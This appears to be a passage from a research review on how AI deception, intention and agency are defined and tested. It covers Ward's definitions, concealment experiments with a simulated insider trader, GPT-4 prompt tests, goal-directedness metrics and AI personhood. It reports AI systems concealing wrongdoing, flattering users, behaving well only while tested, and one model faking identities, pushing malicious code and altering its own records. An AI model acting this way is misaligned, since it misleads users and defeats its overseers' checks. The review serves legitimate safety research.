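The check on deception, called *shielding*, is more selective. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. When the program finds a policy that scores better, it tests in every setting whether the signaller deceives the target about a given proposition. It adopts the new policy only if it finds no deception.

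| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Best policy, deceptive | Best policy, deceptive |
| Influence removed | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but useless |
| Deception check | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

These tests are small enough that the best policies can be worked out by hand. Each game has only one time-step, and the target's policy is fixed. Sahbane and colleagues note that checking every setting may become intractable in larger problems, and that they do not know whether the method reliably finds good policies. The designer also has to specify which proposition to check, which is a serious limitation for systems that can mislead people about almost anything.

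In 2023, Ward also studied selective falsehood in language models and how it varied with model size. Models have changed so much since then that the study is now mainly of historical interest.

### Does deception require intention?

In SmartVault, an example adapted from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, an AI system reports whether a diamond is in a vault. The system is scored only on accuracy, so it gives coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand, and the operator has to guess. Under Ward's 2022 definition, which did not require intention, the system has an incentive to deceive the operator. Under the 2023 definition, it does not deceive the operator, because its score does not depend on what the operator concludes.

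Other researchers still define deception by its effects. *AI deception*, a 2023 survey by Peter Park and colleagues, defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The survey began as a critique of Meta's claim that its Diplomacy-playing program CICERO was honest. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment in which language models play the social deduction game *Among Us*, treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes.

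A November 2025 survey led from Peking University, also titled *AI deception*, gives a more formal definition. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the signaller, the response is rational given the receiver's belief, and that belief conflicts with the signaller's own. The definition doesn't refer to intention, but it still needs an account of what the signaller believes. It also allows the receiver's belief to be true, so someone who tries to lie but accidentally tells the truth could count as deceiving.

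Park's definition looks at effects, so nobody has to establish what a system was aiming at. But Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, says the definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. Park's examples include sycophancy by a model and also malicious use of AI-generated content, where it is the user who intends to deceive.

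Shkolnikov gives the example of a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it. The system does not choose concealment for its effect on anyone, so this is not deception, even though it looks like it. Ward's definition correctly excludes the case, because the system would toss the same coins whatever outcome we guaranteed. Park's definition may also exclude it, because the concealment is not systematic. The example mainly shows that it is a mistake to judge a system by a single output.

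In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (April 2026), Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule use Ward's definition in a scheme that sorts deception research by risk. They chose it because it does not require access to mental states, researchers can test it by changing a system's inputs, and it covers deception by true statements. The last reason matters to them because they had built a game character that misleads players, and 95.8% of its deception was misdirection rather than fabrication, so a fact-checker would miss nearly all of it. This is a good reason to prefer Ward's definition to one based on lying, but not to one based on effects, which also covers misleading truths.

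Their version of the third condition is that the signaller does not operate as though φ is true. Read literally, this condition would mean that the signaller in the war game is not deceptive, because it behaves exactly as a strong signaller would. Ward's wording avoids this problem because the signaller counts as believing φ only if its behaviour also depends on φ.

The two approaches may lead to similar experiments. To distinguish deception from ordinary error, the Peking survey proposes checking whether a false signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the signaller rises, whether it recurs in similar contexts, and whether it changes what the receiver believes and does. The first check is close to Ward's test for intention, since both examine whether the behaviour depends on what the system gains by misleading someone.

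Ward's test and the Peking conditions can still give different results for habits. Suppose training on user approval has left a chatbot with a fixed tendency to praise bad essays, which would continue even if its approval ratings were guaranteed. Under Ward's test, the chatbot has no intention to deceive, unless we treat the training process as part of the agent. The Peking conditions could still hold if users respond to the praise with high ratings and we can show that the chatbot "believes" the essays are bad. The missing intention hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release the chatbot, because users are misled either way. It matters more to someone trying to fix the problem. Retraining might remove a habit, but a system that misleads people in order to get good ratings has a reason to find another way to mislead them.

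## Game-playing agents and language models: intention and agency read from behaviour

A tester has to change what the system can gain and see whether it acts differently to tell a habit from an aim. Definition 6 is hard to use here because it requires the agent's own model of the world and its utilities, which nobody can simply read off a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour.

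### Behavioural intention

They treat the system as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes any intervention on the environment and returns the policy the system would follow in response. Under Definition 13, a system *behaviourally intends* to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its policy. In symbols, the condition is

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y set to its values under π in the settings W),

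where Γ is the policy oracle, M is the environment and π is the system's policy in M. As in Definition 6, Y and W must cover the outcome in question and be as small as possible.

The irrigation test on Alice does not require the tester to know her scores or list any reference policies, but the definition counts any change of policy, whatever the reason. A program that chose its replies by scrambling the letters of the prompt would respond differently after almost any edit, so it would seem to intend nearly everything. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems. They consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the model of a utility-maximising agent.

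### When behaviour reveals the agent's reasons

The two definitions agree under two assumptions (Theorem 14). The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning its policy maximises expected utility under every possible intervention. It must also prefer its policy to an alternative only when its policy yields strictly more utility.

To prove this, suppose that guaranteeing some outcomes makes the agent switch from π to π̂. The guarantee doesn't change what π is worth, because π would have produced those outcomes anyway. If switching was optimal, π̂ with the guarantee must be worth at least as much as π, which is the main condition of Definition 6. Conversely, suppose that condition holds. If π̂ with the guarantee is worth more than π, an optimal agent has to switch. If they are worth the same, the agent switches by the second assumption.

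Both assumptions are strong. No real system acts perfectly under every intervention. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, was close enough because it adapted to many different tasks. They also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a nearly optimal agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. But the theorem behind the test gives no error rate for agents that are only nearly optimal.

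The recommender shows why the second assumption matters. If the user will watch whatever happens, every policy scores 1, so the system has no reason either to stop or to continue showing addictive content. If it continues, the behavioural test detects no intention, although under Definition 6 the system intentionally causes people to watch. Alice does stop, because watering lowers her score by a point. The test is most reliable when the system is penalised for the behaviour. Lying may carry little penalty for a language model, so a model that keeps lying after the lie has become unnecessary may still have had a reason to start.

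Even under both assumptions, the definitions can disagree when the agent has several alternatives. If burning her house down is one of Alice's options, Definition 6 implies that she waters partly to keep it standing. Definition 13, the behavioural definition, gives the more sensible answer that she does not, provided that lighting a fire takes a little effort. Guaranteeing growth is enough to stop her watering, so the smallest set leaves out the house. The published proof shows that guaranteeing both growth and the house would change her policy, but it does not rule out that guaranteeing less would do the same.

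### An agent that ignored the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to collect a coin. By default the player starts at the left end and the coin is at the right end, so an agent can succeed in training by looking for the coin or by just running to the end. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and co-authors found that an agent trained this way ignored the coin when they moved it.

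Ward and colleagues apply Definition 13 to this result. The agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. They conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not.

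They could not check every set of outcomes that included the coin, so strictly the test shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason. Awarding the coin at the start would be a cleaner test than putting it in front of the agent, which doesn't quite guarantee that the agent gets it.

Kenton and colleagues draw a wider boundary around trained systems that includes the training process. The coin could still be a goal of the first agent and its training process combined. But developers deploy only the finished agent, and its goal was to reach the end of the level.

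### GPT-4, the ambulance and the banana

For language models, Ward and colleagues treat the prompt as the environment. They add a sentence that guarantees an outcome, and count the policy as changed if the new reply differs in meaning. They tried this on GPT-4 in a few dialogues, which are now mainly of historical interest.

In one, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user said an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help.

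In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user had suggested an apple, it went on hinting, so it did not intend the user to say "apple". They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first, then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey". On their account, GPT-4 intended the first word as a means to the second.

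In the last, more awkward case, a user asked GPT-4 for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, Definition 13 implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it. It would then resemble Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the test would have wrongly ascribed an intention to it. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful once the user explicitly mentioned C-4. In that case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

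Both readings predict a translation followed by a refusal, so these replies don't show which is correct. The added sentence both guaranteed that the user knew how to make C-4 and revealed the text's subject to GPT-4. A tester could separate these effects by naming C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's knowledge would not explain the change. But this would not show whether GPT-4 had recognised the text the first time. Asking it to identify the text would show only that it could, not that it did so while translating.

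The second reading does not establish a harmful intention either. If GPT-4 was trying to provide an accurate translation, what the user learned from it could have been a side-effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

A changed reply may also reflect suggestibility. In an experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. Even when the agent had put at least 95% probability on the move it would otherwise have made, it switched in 62.5% of cases. This is a reason to compare the guarantee with other added sentences, as Ward and colleagues did with the apple. They did not repeat the dialogues or report error rates, so chance could also explain some of the changes.

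### Two models and an insider trade

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, has since run larger experiments of a similar kind, reported in a September 2026 preprint that does not cite Ward. The experiments used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Because anyone can run such models and inspect their calculations, Shkolnikov could measure the probability each one assigned to a truthful and a misleading answer before it produced either.

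In one experiment, the models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. They favoured the true answer in most cases, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they could sometimes still give a false one. Where the usual settings allowed a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false.

The main experiments adapt a stock-trading scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and co-authors published in 2023. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. Amy, the manager, asks whether Alpha knew about the merger in advance. In one version Amy doesn't know what prompted the trade, and in the other she already knows about the tip. Alpha's answer doesn't affect its profits.

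| Increase in preference for concealment, in percentage points | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Amy does not know, compared with Amy knows | 33 | 13 |
| The same, when "no" is the concealing answer | 59 | 25 |
| The same, when "yes" is the concealing answer | 8 | 1 |
| Prompt supplies the tactic, compared with only the goal and circumstances | 48 | 24 |

The first row suggests that the models conceal more when concealment can work. But for Qwen, reversing the question from "Did you know?" to "Was this unknown to you?" nearly removed the effect. The wording should not matter so much if the models were simply trying to keep Amy from finding out.

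This also differs from Ward's test. Telling the model that Amy knows makes concealment useless, much as the tap water in Alice's third column made watering useless, whereas Definition 13 requires guaranteeing that Amy stays ignorant. A follow-up experiment included a case where Amy has no record of the trade's origin and will not read the report. The first run failed its checks that the models had understood the set-up, and the second could not establish that Amy's expected beliefs explained the effect.

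The last row of the table concerns where the deception comes from. Shkolnikov told the models to protect the profits and warned that naming the source would forfeit them. A further version added the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised concealment sharply. When the models could reason first, the gap was still about 36 and 29 points after Shkolnikov removed any reasoning that had already given away the answer.

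This shows that researchers should not treat a model that follows a deceptive script as though it had devised one. It doesn't show that models cannot devise a deceptive tactic themselves, as the preprint acknowledges, and one would expect models trained to follow instructions to conceal more when told to. Ward's definition of intention does not distinguish between following a script and devising one. GPT-4's goal of getting someone to say "banana" came from the prompt, but Ward and colleagues still count its hints as intentional.

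### Agency by degrees

In his 2025 paper on personhood, Ward says that a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of mental states such as beliefs and goals. He considers this essentially equivalent to the system adapting robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program may adapt well, but only within chess. A language model can handle many more situations, but it may also respond to irrelevant details of the prompt.

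To measure agency by degrees, one needs some way of scoring how well a goal explains behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose one. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese, but sometimes errs, gives a probability of 0.8 to the correct side. The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probability, minus the same figure for random guessing:

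0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the goal predicts behaviour, whether the mouse pursues the goal or avoids it.

The score depends on which variables the researcher chooses and on where the system operates. On ordinary CoinRun levels, running to the end also gets the coin, so the first agent could appear directed towards the coin on this measure. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones in such cases.

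Another difficulty is that an agent may want something but lack the ability to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore divide a model's improvement over random performance on a task by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its abilities. If block towers built at random average 15 cm, the model could build one of 18 cm by fully using its abilities, and it builds one of 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or two-thirds. They estimated these abilities from separate tasks, such as measuring a block. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger job.

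Ward's behavioural test also has this problem, since a system might keep its policy because it did not understand the guarantee. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system with bad goals could behave well during a test because that is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with analysis of the model's internal representations.

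Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities, such as by swapping the cheese for bread, but there is always a finer description to test. On their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Ward could accept much of this, because his criterion is whether a description is useful. Testers still have to decide which descriptions matter, and for safety these will usually be the ones that predict different behaviour after deployment.

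Regulators may want a single score instead. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes rating systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then averaging the ratings. It gives a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant about 3.0, the second-highest of five levels, and suggests that a lawyer should approve the assistant's key clauses. Developers could lower the score by limiting the system's memory or its freedom to start tasks. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet validated the test. Definition 13 is meant to identify which outcomes a system intends, but an average score does not.

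### Whose objective is it?

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, so following an objective well is not enough. A language model's behaviour depends on its training, its prompt and some randomness that supplies no objective. If these explain the behaviour, it is not evidence that the model has an additional objective of its own. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has established such agency from deceptive behaviour.

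According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities during a cybersecurity test and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. On Ward's definition, the model intended to get the approval if it would not have created the fake identities if the maintainer had already been going to approve the code. Testers could check this. Shkolnikov would want to know where the objective came from, and the testers had supplied the model's overall goal.

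Requiring an agent to have an objective of its own has some appeal, because we would not blame an actor for a character's lies, and an objective that disappears with the prompt is easier to remove than one that persists in the model. But the requirement is hard to apply consistently. Shkolnikov grants agency to bacteria and the Venus flytrap, partly because their surroundings do not fully specify their internal state. Yet evolution gave the flytrap its objectives, much as training gives a model its tendencies, and the prompt does not fully specify a model's internal state either. An outside origin therefore either rules out the flytrap as an agent or leaves open that a trained model is one.

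In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) suggest that an objective can belong to a whole system without belonging to any of its parts. In some learning systems, an *actor* chooses actions that a *critic* rates highly, while the critic learns to predict the reward. Neither part maximises the reward, but the system they form does. This matters for language models run by software that calls them repeatedly until a task is finished. Shkolnikov separates the agency of the model from that of the wider system, but a safety tester may need to assess both.

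Jørgensen and colleagues ascribe agency to a group when doing so predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, voting on pollution levels. When each country adopted its median voter's choice, treating the countries as agents cut the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating them as agents increased the error by 9%. They also note that anything counts as an agent if we say it is equally happy with every outcome, but such a description doesn't help predict what it will do. Ward's criterion of usefulness needs to exclude such descriptions too.

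Ward does consider whether a system's goals are its own, but he treats this as part of self-awareness. A system could therefore be an agent in his sense while pursuing goals it has never examined. His disagreement with Shkolnikov is thus partly about what the word "agency" means. It still matters for testing, because changing a system's environment can provide evidence of agency in Ward's sense but perhaps never in Shkolnikov's.

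### From agents to persons

Ward treats agency as one of three necessary conditions for personhood. The second is theory of mind, meaning beliefs or intentions about others' mental states, and the ability to use it in communication. The third is self-awareness, which includes knowing facts about oneself, recognising that they apply to oneself, learning about oneself by introspection, and reflecting on one's goals in a way that can change them. He leaves open whether a person also needs a body or a stable identity. Identity is a puzzle for software that can run as many copies at once.

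In early 2025, Ward found the evidence inconclusive. Language models did better than people on some tests of theory of mind, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The models showed some ability to introspect, but he knew of no evaluations of whether they could reflect on their goals.

In a later test of introspection, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters forced models to reply with a random word. When asked about it, the models typically said, correctly, that they had not meant to say it. They might have introspected by consulting a record of what they had been about to say, or they might have reread the conversation and worked out what they would have said, which an outside observer could also do.

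Others have extended Ward's conditions or rejected his approach. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) adds independent thought, a continuous identity and first-person authority (the ability to describe one's own mental states accurately without needing evidence). The paper acknowledges that nobody can verify this authority from outside, so it gives up the testability Ward wanted. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a set of obligations that society can assign where they solve a problem, such as deciding who answers for an AI system with no owner. Fourie similarly separates legal from moral agency, since a corporation can own property and be sued without anyone settling whether it is a moral agent.

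These practical approaches may be enough for deciding who pays for damage, but they don't address Ward's ethical worry that controlling AI systems may be untenable if they are persons. He also sees a safety problem, because a system that can reflect on its goals might reject any that people had imposed by coercion.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights for AI systems are compatible with the ability to shut them down. It suggests that systems nobody can align would probably not qualify for personhood, so the law would not stop people from fitting them with off-switches. This helps only if we can identify those systems. A system that hides its goals during testing might appear to qualify, and Ward's conditions for personhood would not exclude it, since people can be deceptive too.
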